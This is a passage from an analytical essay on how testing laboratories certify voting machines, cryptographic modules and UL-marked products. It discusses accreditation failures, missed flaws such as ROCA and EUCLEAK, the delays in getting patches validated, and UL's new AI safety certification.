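A gap like that can occur without anyone wanting a lenient result. Ciber's reliance on the manufacturers' tests is closer to capture, because each test will reflect its manufacturer's reading of the standard.

The EAC withheld interim accreditation, which barred Ciber from approving new systems in most states. In September it told the company to develop standardised tests and to stop relying on test plans that makers suggested, according to *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007). The public learned of this only on 4 January 2007, when the New York Times published *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007). Ciber told the newspaper that its testing had not been incomplete or flawed and that it had merely failed to document all of it "to the E.A.C.'s liking", but no outsider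 could check that claim without the documentation.

Local election officials had not known either. In the meantime, Ciber could still certify software patches, including fixes for problems that surfaced before the November 2006 elections, according to *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*, an article on internetnews.com. The EAC's executive director explained that the agency and NIST had thought it improper to publish documents from an unfinished assessment (Wilkey, 2007, *Release of assessment reports and other documentation related to CIBER's interim accreditation*). That rule is fair for a new laboratory, but it is harder to defend for a company that had already tested most of the country's voting software.

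Ciber never got the interim accreditation. Some of its answers to the EAC in January 2007 still read "TBD", and by May Wyle had hired two of its employees, including the head of the voting unit. Ciber then applied under the permanent programme. NIST (2008) reports that its assessors found 20 nonconformities, most requiring changes to management documents, and that Ciber resolved them on paper by the following spring. The EAC accredited the company on 7 October 2008 and arranged to observe its testing on site, according to its *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008).

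### SysTest's suspension

Three weeks later, NIST suspended SysTest Labs of Denver, one of the first laboratories in the permanent programme. The EAC had complained that summer about an email in which SysTest seemed to rely too heavily on a voting machine maker, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), to plan the tests of an ES&S system, and seemed to treat certification as the goal.

NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008) reports that eight federal observers watched SysTest at work in mid-October, and that the testers seemed to them to be running the tests for the first time. Some experienced staff had moved to work on voting systems for individual states. Three test methods failed because of a faulty procedure, a tester's mistake or unfamiliarity with the set-up. The observers also pointed out anomalies that the testers had not reported. SysTest said its policy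 was to validate its methods while testing real voting equipment. NIST called this unacceptable, because a laboratory that does so can't tell whether a problem lies in the machine or in the test.

The EAC's *Suspension of Accreditation* (2008) includes SysTest's reply. The company said that the visitors could watch only first runs that week, and that they had admitted other laboratories had similar difficulties with validation. It also quoted a letter in which the EAC had cleared it over its dealings with manufacturers. The last point seems fair. When NIST restored the accreditation on 26 February 2009, it wrote in *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009) that nobody had alleged a direct breach of ethics and that it had been concerned about the appearance of one. The evidence of poor test methods is much stronger, and SysTest accepted most of the recommendations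 about them.

By then SysTest had documented and validated its methods, changed its staff and retrained them. The EAC lifted its own suspension of SysTest on 5 March.

### What California found in approved systems

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired University of California computer scientists to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. All three systems had passed federal testing, and the state had approved them. Separate teams read the source code, attacked the machines, studied the documents and checked whether disabled voters could use the machines.

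David Wagner, who led the source-code review, told a conference that the teams had found significant security problems in every system (Wagner, *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*). One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Hart's polling-place machines let the county's computer overwrite their software without checking that the instruction was genuine. Diebold's touchscreens stored votes in the order people cast them, along with the time, which endangered the secret ballot.

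Diebold's system could also spread a virus. An attacker would put malicious data on the memory card from one machine. When officials loaded that card on election night, it would infect the county's computers, which would then write the virus onto the cards for every polling place at the next election. Wagner said that one person with no special access could start the infection.

*Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) compared the two laboratories' reports on the Diebold system. It found Wyle's reasonably thorough, but found that Ciber's 16-page report on the software did not describe its methods or results well enough for a reader to judge them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether Ciber missed the security flaws or never looked for them. Hoke and Kettyle also found that the system Diebold supplied for the review differed from the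 certified one. It had an uncertified component, and many of its security settings were off.

*Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the attack teams did not assume any of the protective procedures that counties or makers might have adopted. Locked storage, seals and watchful poll workers would make many attacks harder, but they gave counties no protection against an insider whose job was to handle the machines.

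On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems and reapproved them under stricter conditions, according to the California Secretary of State. A fourth system, InkaVote Plus from ES&S, lost its approval the same day and regained it conditionally in January 2008. ES&S had not submitted it in time for the review, according to Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review*.

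Bowen also issued rules for hand counts after elections. A check against paper can work even if the laboratory missed the flaw. Suppose a virus switched the votes on 2% of ballots (an invented figure), enough to reverse a lead of just under four percentage points. If officials drew 149 paper ballots at random and compared each with the machine's record of it, the chance of missing every altered one would be

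0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 4.9%

The paper has to show what the voter chose, and officials need a machine record for each ballot. Hand-counting whole precincts doesn't require those records, but officials have to count many more ballots to get the same assurance.

### Who decides that a change is minor

The EAC's *Changes to Certified Systems* (2025) divides changes to certified systems into two classes. A modification goes through testing and certification again. A "de minimis" change is one that does not materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation.

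The maker proposes the class of a change and gives its reasons. The laboratory then decides independently whether to endorse the change as minor or reclassify it as a modification. The EAC makes the final decision on every change the laboratory endorses, and the maker may not install it as a minor change without written approval. Under such a rule, Volkswagen would have had to persuade two other organisations that its steering-wheel update was minor.

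The laboratory has mixed financial incentives in this decision. If it reclassifies a change, it may get a larger testing job, but it also delays a client who can choose another laboratory next time.

For years the EAC used the minor class mainly for hardware. In the EAC's *Notice of Clarification NOC 19-01* (2019), it extended the class to software, citing fast-changing cybersecurity threats and new demands from states and counties. A minor software change should

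- update a discrete component without affecting the system's overall functionality;
- leave the counting logic alone, although it may change the format of reports;
- not affect accuracy;
- not harm functionality, performance, accessibility, usability, safety or security;
- keep the certified configuration;
- take the laboratory less than about 100 hours to review or test.

The laboratory must supply fingerprints and a trusted build of each changed module. The 100-hour limit is based on how long a change takes to check, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A one-line edit to a password check might take only an hour to review but expose the whole system to attack, so catching dangerous changes depends mostly on the security condition.

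### From version 5.17 to 5.17S

The EAC certified Democracy Suite 5.17, a paper-ballot system from Dominion Voting Systems, on 16 March 2023. Dominion also wanted a version for state certification, 5.17S, which would add the ability to send results from ballot scanners over cellular or analogue modems, and support for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference.

Ranked-choice voting changes how the software counts, and the modems change the configuration, so neither addition would fit the EAC's minor class. The laboratory Pro V&V treated 5.17S as a modification of 5.17 and worked out which tests the modification needed, according to its *Test Report Dominion Voting Systems Democracy Suite (D-Suite) System Version 5.17S* (2023).

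Pro V&V reviewed the source code that had changed since 5.17 and the documents Dominion had revised. It compiled a first build, verified it and then made the trusted build. It checked the equipment against the documentation, tested the new features, and checked whether the changes had broken existing functions. It ran the whole system through the stages of an election, with two units of each of three scanner models, and confirmed that results sent by modem arrived. Its report is dated 17 April, a month after the EAC certified the earlier version.

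A laboratory can work this quickly because it retests only what changed. That is reasonable when a change affects only its own part of the program. Adding a modem affects more, because it lets outside data reach old code whose programmers may have assumed that no such data would come. Pro V&V's list of required tests does not include trying to break in through the modems, though the source-code review could have caught some weaknesses.

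### Old operating systems and late patches

Pro V&V tested 5.17S against the 2005 federal guidelines. The parts list includes Windows 10 and, on the ballot-marking devices, Android 8.1, and it gives Java 6 as the minimum version. Android 8.1 was released in 2017, and Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025. A maker that moves to a newer operating system has to show that the voting software still works on it, so makers tend to keep the old one. Keeping the machines off the internet reduces the risk of running old software, but a modem for sending results restores some of that risk.

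Certification is only part of the delay in patching. In June 2022 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published nine vulnerabilities in the ballot-marking device of an earlier version of Democracy Suite. Nine months later, the EAC certified version 5.17, which included fixes. Georgia, which would have had to update tens of thousands of devices, then decided to wait another 20 months, until after the November 2024 election. Makers and users of certified security products face similar delays.

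The EAC adopted its newest guidelines, VVSG 2.0, in February 2021 but did not certify a system under them until 2025, when it certified Hart's Verity Vanguard. Laboratories first had to qualify for the new tests, and manufacturers had to redesign products they could still sell under the old rules.

The EAC's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* (2023) is meant to get makers to adopt new standards while letting counties maintain the older machines they own. Twelve months after the first laboratory qualifies to test against a major new version of the VVSG, the EAC stops accepting new systems under earlier versions. It still accepts maintenance of older systems, including security updates, fixes for faults already reported to it, replacements for discontinued parts and changes required by state law. EAC staff have five business days after receiving the paperwork to decide whether a change qualifies, and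 a laboratory must still examine the change.

Existing certificates stay valid, and counties may keep buying the older systems. The security exception lets a maker fix a known vulnerability without meeting an entirely new standard, which removes one bad reason for leaving it unfixed. It also lets the maker keep an old design in use for a long time.

### Fewer laboratories and a new manual

Ciber was the fifth accredited laboratory in 2008. By 2023 there were only two, Pro V&V and SLI Compliance (formerly SysTest). It helps that voting machine makers have little room to shop around with so few laboratories. But each laboratory depends on a handful of clients, and the EAC would find it hard to suspend either one because that would halt half of the country's testing capacity.

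On 6 March 2026 the EAC's four commissioners approved a new laboratory manual. The EAC's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) lists the changes. The EAC will no longer grant waivers for conflicts of interest. The manual gives laboratories guidance on turning the standard's requirements into test cases, a weak point at both Ciber and SysTest. A laboratory with emergency accreditation must promptly apply for ordinary accreditation.

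The manual also rewords the ban on conflicts of interest. Read literally, the old text treated a laboratory's financial stake in its own work as a conflict. The new text forbids a laboratory from having a financial stake in the voting systems it tests. The new wording is clearer, but makers still pay the laboratories that test their systems.

Changes to the companion manual for makers may matter more to voters. Makers must report anomalies within two days instead of 15. Within five business days of delivering a system, they must also name each state or local jurisdiction using it. If a fault appeared in one county, the EAC could then quickly find the others with the same system.

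### Failed laboratories and claims of altered elections

The new manual also addresses a dispute over the laboratories' accreditation certificates. Some members of the public thought an old date or an unexpected signature on a certificate meant that the laboratory was no longer accredited. The confusion over dates was understandable, because an earlier manual said that accreditation expired on the date shown. But the same passage let a laboratory keep its accreditation while the EAC processed a renewal, and federal law requires a vote of the commissioners to revoke accreditation. The EAC removed the expiry date from the certificates in 2021.

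The laboratories' lapses and the machines' defects are good reasons to distrust the testing of that period, but they are not evidence that anyone used the flaws to change a result. Ciber could not document its tests, and Freeman found some that nobody had run. The EAC said in 2007 that it had not tried to determine whether those weaknesses had caused trouble with specific machines. Machines in various places had failed to start, recorded votes for the wrong candidate or had difficulty tallying. Michael Shamos, who examined voting systems for Pennsylvania, told the New York Times that about half of those he saw had significant defects the laboratories should have caught. The California teams studied what an attacker could do, but did not investigate past elections.

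Paper ballots allow a more direct test. After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand, most of them from an earlier version of Democracy Suite. The count confirmed the winner the machines had reported and turned up several thousand ballots that county workers had failed to scan or upload.

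## Security certificates for cryptographic products

Cryptographic products encrypt data, prove identities and sign documents. They include the chips in passports and bank cards and the software libraries that protect web traffic. A buyer cannot tell whether they are secure by using them, because text encrypted with a broken cipher looks as scrambled as text encrypted with a sound one. Many governments therefore buy only certified products, mostly under the American standard FIPS 140 or the international Common Criteria. In both schemes the maker chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, and an official body reviews the laboratory's work before it issues the certificate.

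### What FIPS 140 tests

FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the libraries, chips or devices that do the encryption inside larger products. NIST, the American standards institute that also accredits voting laboratories, runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. US federal agencies and many companies and foreign governments require validation before they buy or use such a product, according to NIST's *Executive Summary*.

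The laboratory checks that the module computes approved algorithms correctly, handles its keys as the standard requires and runs self-tests. The standard has four levels. Ordinary software can reach Level 1, which requires no special physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. A Level 3 device must resist intrusion and erase its keys when someone opens it, and Level 4 requires the strongest protection, including against abnormal voltages and temperatures. A higher level mostly adds physical protection, so a Level 3 device can contain the same programming mistake as a Level 1 library.

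### What Common Criteria tests

Under Common Criteria, laboratories evaluate a product against a document in which the maker states what the product protects and how. Patel (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* that the resulting certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration. It does not cover features that the maker left outside the evaluated boundary, even if customers use those features most. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

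The traditional levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and describe how deeply the laboratory examined the product. At EAL1 it mainly tests functions from the outside, at EAL4 it also studies the design and source code, and EAL7 requires a mathematical proof about the design. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the maker chose to add some requirements from higher levels. A separate scale from 1 to 5 rates how capable an attacker the laboratory imitates, and passport chips usually have to meet the highest level.

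The United States has dropped EALs and tests each product against a fixed list of requirements for its category. Patel explains that the search for vulnerabilities in these evaluations is modest. The laboratory looks for publicly known flaws that might apply and tries to exploit them as an attacker with limited time and standard equipment would. Buyers probably expect "penetration testing" to be more thorough.

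### Patched or validated

A FIPS certificate names a module version. When the maker patches the module, the certificate still covers only the old version. An agency must then either keep running the validated version with its flaw or install the patch and run unvalidated cryptography, which NIST regards as giving the data no protection. Under Common Criteria, Patel finds the same split among products in use, "some patched out of conformance, some conformant and exposed".

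*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that makers may hesitate to improve a certified product because the change invalidates its certification.

Developers can also begin work on validating a new version before an earlier version's validation is finished. The cryptographic module for Go, a widely used programming language, entered review as version 1.0.0 in December 2025. By February 2026, its maintainers had the algorithm certificate for version 1.26.0 and were drafting that version's validation documents, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

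### How a patch gets validated

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a validated library, and the flaw receives a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The maker writes a fix within a week. The repaired version then has to pass through several steps:

1. The maker gives the new version to an accredited laboratory, which works out how much security-relevant code has changed.
2. The laboratory repeats the tests that the change could affect. If the maker altered an algorithm, the new code also has to pass NIST's algorithm tests.
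3. The laboratory picks a revalidation route. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists more than ten, including one for catalogued vulnerabilities.
4. NIST reviews the report and adds the repaired version to the certificate.

NIST processes vulnerability fixes faster than full validations. Under the older FIPS 140-2, it also waived its fee for these fixes to encourage patching and left the certificate's expiry date unchanged, according to *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, a guide from the accredited laboratory atsec. But if more than 30% of a module's security-relevant part had changed, the module counted as new and needed a full validation.

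A full validation is slow. At the start of 2026, the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a research site that archives NIST's public list, tracks one Intel module for 341 days, including 250 spent waiting for a reviewer. Sec-certs also recorded an Amazon module that had been on the list for at least 826 days by May 2026.

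The fast route is therefore valuable, but only for modules that already have a certificate. Go's maintainers could not have used it for a flaw in version 1.0.0 while that version was still in review.

### What the new standard did to the queue

NIST has spent several years replacing FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3. From April 2022 it accepted 140-2 submissions only if they left the expiry date unchanged, and it set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use 140-2 modules in new systems. Makers therefore needed a new validation even for modules that worked well. Many also had to change their code, because 140-3 requires every module to indicate when it is using an approved algorithm (atsec, *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)*, 2020).

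All this work went to a small group of reviewers. But the change of standard cannot be the only cause of the delays, because CyberScoop reports that the backlog was already nearly two years long in 2020.

In 2024 NIST tried issuing interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) described the queue as much improved, but Lawlor (2025), of the laboratory Lightship Security, told a conference that the certificates had not significantly shortened the waits. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people.

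Lawlor also reported that makers could no longer submit revalidations under 140-2. For roughly the last year of the old standard, a maker that fixed a flaw in a 140-2 module therefore could not add the repaired version to its certificate. Until a 140-3 version was ready, its customers had to either keep using the validated version with the flaw or install a repaired version that had not been validated.

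The list grew to 295 modules by 28 June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and fell to 198 by 10 September, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* (2026). On 24 November it stood at 182 in NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026). Only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, eight of them for less than a month. More than a third of the modules NIST listed by name were waiting for a laboratory or maker to answer comments or resubmit.

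By late 2026 the long wait for a reviewer had largely disappeared, but validation still took months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later NIST's list still showed it at the comment stage. Meanwhile, 140-2 modules without a successor were no longer accepted for new federal systems, even if nobody had found anything wrong with them.

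### ROCA

Both schemes can also miss a flaw that was in the product from the start. In 2017 researchers announced one such flaw, ROCA, in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon.

The flaw concerned RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing. An RSA key pair depends on two large secret prime numbers, and finding such primes is slow on a small chip. Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners statistically analyzed many keys generated by smartcards, without taking a chip apart or reading its code. They found that the primes from Infineon's chips followed a pattern, which let anyone with the public key calculate the private one. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common length, cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, according to CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the discoverers' own account.

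Svenda (2025), one of the discoverers, estimated in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* that one to two billion chips were affected, including 25 to 30% of the world's trusted platform modules (TPMs). TPMs are chips that protect start-up and disk encryption in computers.

The flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation had been in certified devices since at least 2012, about five years before its discovery. Some devices had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, and others had FIPS 140-2 validation. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the software library that contained Fast Prime, the flawed algorithm, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification, according to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*. The repaired version also needed certification.

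It is hard to say how many evaluations missed ROCA, because certified products build on one another. Starting from the certificates of two affected chips, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) found more than 100 others that referred to them. A laboratory that evaluates a passport normally relies on the chip's existing certificate, so few of those evaluations would have re-examined how the chip generated its primes.

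These links between certificates also failed as a warning system. In June 2017, all EU governments received an Austrian company's incident memo, which named two affected products and their supplier but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used the same library on a different certified chip, so following the certificates from the named products would not have led to the cards. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

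### EUCLEAK

A chip can compute every signature correctly and still leak its key, for instance if a step takes slightly longer for some secret values than for others. Instruments near the chip can detect such differences in its electromagnetic emissions. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports such a leak in another part of Infineon's cryptographic library.

Roche works at NinjaLab, a small French security company. The target was the YubiKey 5, a widely used key for logging in to websites. Roche first found a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip and worked out from its emissions how the library computed signatures. The project began in early 2022 and was closed "definitely" in the summer of 2023, but it succeeded in March 2024. An attacker needs the device for a few minutes, along with expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche therefore advised people to keep using affected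 keys, which still protect well against fake login pages.

Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had gone undetected through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The chip families in Roche's tables have 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports, which cover smaller changes.

If each of 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw (an invented figure), the chance that all of them missed it would have been

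0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%

The evaluations were probably not independent of one another. A laboratory that re-evaluates a chip can build on earlier results, and evaluators tend to test for published attacks. Roche knew of no earlier attack on this version of the algorithm, which was considered safe according to a 2020 research paper. Missing this vulnerability is still harder to excuse than missing ROCA, which took new mathematics to exploit, because the laboratories could read the source code and Roche could not.

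Roche informed the companies in April 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own. It released new firmware on 6 May, but owners cannot update the firmware on existing keys. Infineon had a working patch by late July. Most of its chips in use cannot receive a new library either, so they will stay vulnerable until they are replaced. The German office later issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

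### Three repairs

NIST has already automated its algorithm tests. A server sends inputs to the module and checks its answers. Since the server can generate new inputs for each test, a maker cannot store the right answers in advance, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes a project to automate the rest of the validation. Laboratories would submit their evidence as structured data instead of long documents that reviewers have to read. CyberScoop reports that NIST eventually aims to finish validations in days.

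Testing each version for correct answers would help a lot when certified software changes, but it would catch few of the flaws that laboratories miss in the version they test. Keys with the ROCA flaw worked normally, and the signatures that EUCLEAK exploited were valid, so the affected products would have passed. A test catches such flaws only if somebody thought to check the pattern of the keys or the timing of the computation.

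Common Criteria lets certifiers maintain a certificate after a small change without a full evaluation. The maker analyses the effect of the change, and the certifier publishes a short maintenance report. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such reports for products with known vulnerabilities. One product kept a vulnerable feature, and its manual was changed to make sure the feature stayed switched off. Another was certified with three publicly known flaws that were fixed three years later. Several makers argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but their reasoning is in files that outsiders cannot read.

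The EU's newer version of Common Criteria, known as EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and goes further. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, a maker may have its patching process evaluated together with the product. What happens next depends on the patch:

- If it affects only functions outside the evaluated part, the maker reports it within five working days and the certificate stays as it is.
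- If it makes a minor change that the maker had described in advance, the maker can release it and must send it to the laboratory within the same period.
- If it repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the maker can release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

The last rule addresses the worst case of having to choose between a patched version and a certified one, because users can install an urgent fix before the paperwork is complete. But makers do not have to use the rule, larger changes for less serious flaws still go through the ordinary process, and chips that do not accept updates still cannot be patched.

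### Faster flaw-finding in 2026

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Few of those flaws are in cryptographic modules, but a certified firewall or operating system contains much other code.

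A simple model shows what a higher rate does to certified products. Suppose flaws turn up at random at a rate of λ a year, the maker fixes each one at once, and every fix then needs w years of review. The share of the time in which no fix is waiting for review, so that the certified version is also the repaired one, is

e^(−λw)

The table uses invented rates.

| Flaws per year | Review takes one month | Review takes six months |
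|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 37% |
| 4 | 72% | 14% |

Only the product of the flaw rate λ and the review time w matters, so if flaws turn up twice as often, reviews must take half as long to leave users no worse off. NIST has cut its backlog by more than half, from nearly two years to about six months, but this took more than five years, while the number of recorded flaws doubled in one year. The EUCC rule for critical flaws works better when flaws become more frequent, because the user's wait no longer depends on w.

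Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so most unpatched flaws in certified products will probably never hurt anyone, but an agency cannot know in advance which ones will. Laboratories could also use AI to search for flaws before certification, and their access to source code puts them in a better position to do so than most outsiders.

### The case for the laboratories

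The schemes' defenders can reply that the public sees only the flaws that laboratories miss. In the early 2000s, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws during testing in nearly half of the modules and about a quarter of the algorithm implementations it surveyed. These figures suggest that testing then kept many faulty modules off the market, though makers may submit better products today.

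Patel reports that evaluators send a device deliberately broken security certificates to see whether it rejects them, and compare the encryption methods it offers with those its maker claimed. Patel describes such mismatches as recurring problems but gives no rates. The laboratories' detailed reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the flaws that makers had to fix before certification.

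More recently, Janovsky and colleagues linked known vulnerabilities to 362 of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, about 7%. They could match only 684 of the certified products to entries in the vulnerability database, so the 7% is not a failure rate. Among products with known flaws, those that had met stricter requirements for testing and vulnerability analysis tended to have less severe flaws, with correlations of about −0.3. The number of flaws was almost unrelated to the strictness of the evaluation.

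The pattern for severity is evidence that the certification schemes work, although it could also arise because products certified at high levels are simpler or attract different researchers. The comparison leaves out smartcards, which get the most demanding evaluations, because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database.

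## UL and the safety mark on products that update

Most Americans own a lamp, charger or toaster marked with the letters UL in a circle. The mark comes from Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment for fire risk in Chicago in 1894. It published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 and started a label service with regular inspections in 1906.

UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit, publishes the standards, and UL Solutions, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, tests products and licenses the UL mark. US federal law does not require the mark on most household products, but many retailers insist on it or a competitor's equivalent, and electrical codes often call for certified equipment.

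### From the test sample to the factory

A maker sends UL Solutions samples of its product and a description of how it builds them. If the samples meet the standard, UL lists the product and writes a file describing its construction and critical parts. A component such as a relay can instead get "recognition," which UL says covers installation in other equipment by a manufacturer who knows the component's limits.

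An engineer then visits the factory and compares its output with the original requirements. After that first inspection, visits are unannounced and the engineer checks a random sample from the production line, according to UL Solutions. Its *FUStart Presentation June 2023* (2023) says visits are "normally" unannounced and that their frequency depends on the product. The engineer also checks that the factory has calibrated its test instruments, and records any departure from the file in a variation notice, according to *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023). UL's laboratories retest some samples.

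UL's unannounced factory inspections work well for hardware because when a certified product gets worse, the cause is usually a change at the factory. The manufacturer's purchasing staff find a cheaper plastic that burns more easily, or a supplier substitutes a battery cell. UL's engineer can open the product and compare its parts with the file. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, announced all eight of its visits to PIP.

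### What a factory visit cannot see

A connected smoke alarm may leave the factory with version 3 of its software and be running version 9 in someone's home a year later. An engineer who visits the factory then sees the plastic, the sensor and whatever version the production line installs. Nest repaired its smoke alarms in people's homes with an update that didn't pass through a factory.

Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer visits four times a year and the maker releases an update every week. At most four of the year's 52 versions would be current on the day of a visit. More visits would not help much, because comparing parts with a file does not show how a program behaves. The engineer could check the version number against the file, but somebody would still have to assess the new version.

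UL has three standards that deal with parts of this problem. They cover software inside a component, the delivery of updates, and products that operate without human supervision.

### UL 1998: software inside a component

UL 1998, first published in the 1990s, applies to embedded software whose failure could cause fire, electric shock or injury, such as the program that stops a battery from overcharging. An assessor starts from the maker's analysis of what could go wrong and identifies the parts of the program that prevent it. The assessor then checks how those parts respond to hardware faults, such as corrupted memory or a stopped clock, and reviews the maker's tests, development tools and documentation.

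A change to the safety-related software requires a new analysis of its effects and a new identifier, so an inspector can tell the assessed program from a later one. Carmakers' software identification numbers serve a similar purpose. The maker still has to decide which parts of the program affect safety, and a mistake can leave a dangerous change unreviewed.

UL 1998 is the most established of the three. Standards for products such as solar inverters and large batteries refer to it, often alongside alternatives. But it covers only software that is not networked, a limit that made sense when changing a program meant replacing a chip.

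### UL 5500: remote updates

In 2018, UL published UL 5500, a standard for software updates that arrive by download. It covers updates that affect safety or compliance with the product's own standard. The assessor examines the maker's update process, including whether the product accepts only genuine and complete updates, whether the new software suits the hardware, and what happens if the download fails halfway. For example, an oven that loses its connection during an update should not be left with its heating element on.

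A change to the update process calls for reassessment under UL 5500, while a change to the product's behaviour falls under the product standard and, where it applies, UL 1998. A secure update process can therefore deliver a badly designed program to every customer within a day. The maker also has to recognise that an update affects safety, which is easy to miss when the update adds a convenience like Nest's wave feature that could delay an alarm.

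It is hard to tell how widely certifiers use UL 5500 because the mark on an oven or a thermostat does not show which software standards the assessor applied.

### UL 4600: a safety case that has to stay true

UL 4600, published in 2020, covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive with nobody supervising them. It does not cover driver assistance such as Tesla's, where the driver has to watch the road. It requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test.

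One claim in such a case might be that the vehicle will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. That claim would rest on smaller ones about detecting the pedestrian, predicting their path and braking in time, each supported by test results or analysis. The assessor looks for missing hazards, weak evidence and steps in the argument that don't follow. The assessor must be independent of the developers but need not work for an outside laboratory.

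The developer also has to choose measurements that would show when a claim is no longer true, and collect them in the field. Suppose the case relies on a sensor failing at most once in 10,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, drives 30,000 hours in 30 days, so the developer should expect about three failures. If that rate were correct and failures were independent, ten or more would occur only about 0.1% of the time. Ten failures would be a strong reason to reopen the argument, possibly before anyone has been hurt. Deaths are too rare to give such an early warning, as the Dutch figures for Tesla showed.

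The developer must revisit the safety case when the software changes, when the operating area changes, or when field data contradict a claim. This handles changing software better than a factory visit or a fixed expiry date. But the developer also writes the argument, picks the measurements and holds the data, so if it measures the wrong thing, a false claim can go uncorrected for a long time.

UL 4600 is voluntary and used mostly by developers of driverless vehicles. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, drew on it for its safety case, which is a weaker commitment than having an outsider assess conformity with the whole standard.

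### What UL Solutions certifies about AI products

UL Solutions now also certifies AI products against UL 3115, a document it published on 31 October 2025. According to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, UL 3115 applies to uses as different as safety functions in circuit breakers, heating controls and customer-service chatbots. Assessors look at robustness, risk management, bias, privacy, data collection and how the maker manages the product over its life. A product that passes may carry a UL mark for AI safety. The first certificates went to Qcells and Omniconn for what UL Solutions calls autonomous AI systems.

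The assessment is narrower than a buyer might assume. In UL Solutions' interview *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in May that the company was providing the service "entirely through document review; physical testing is not taking place". But he also said in the same interview that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", and the company's website calls the service an "AI safety testing service". These statements are hard to reconcile unless "test" means reading the maker's own test results. A document review can find a missing risk analysis, but it may miss problems when the documents agree with one another, as they did for PIP's auditors.

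Slone said that a certificate covers a specific version and use at one point in time and does not imply that the technology is free of risk. UL Solutions emphasises monitoring and recertification, but does not specify in the interview or on its service page how much retraining would require a new assessment. Brundage and many co-authors, including a UL Solutions employee, propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically when its key assumptions no longer hold, which a printed mark cannot do.

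### Who writes the rules and who earns the fees

UL was a non-profit for most of its history. It moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012, and that company, now UL Solutions, went public in April 2024. The standards body, UL Standards & Engagement, sold the shares and received more than $900 million. It is a separate organisation from UL Solutions but controls it, because it kept the great majority of the votes.

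Critics can point out that a standard requiring more tests brings UL Solutions more work, which benefits the standards body, its main shareholder. UL's defenders can reply that committees of makers, regulators, users and others vote on the standards, so UL Solutions cannot add tests on its own to create work for itself. Intertek, CSA and other competitors also test to UL standards, which limits what UL Solutions can charge but also lets a maker look for the most accommodating laboratory.

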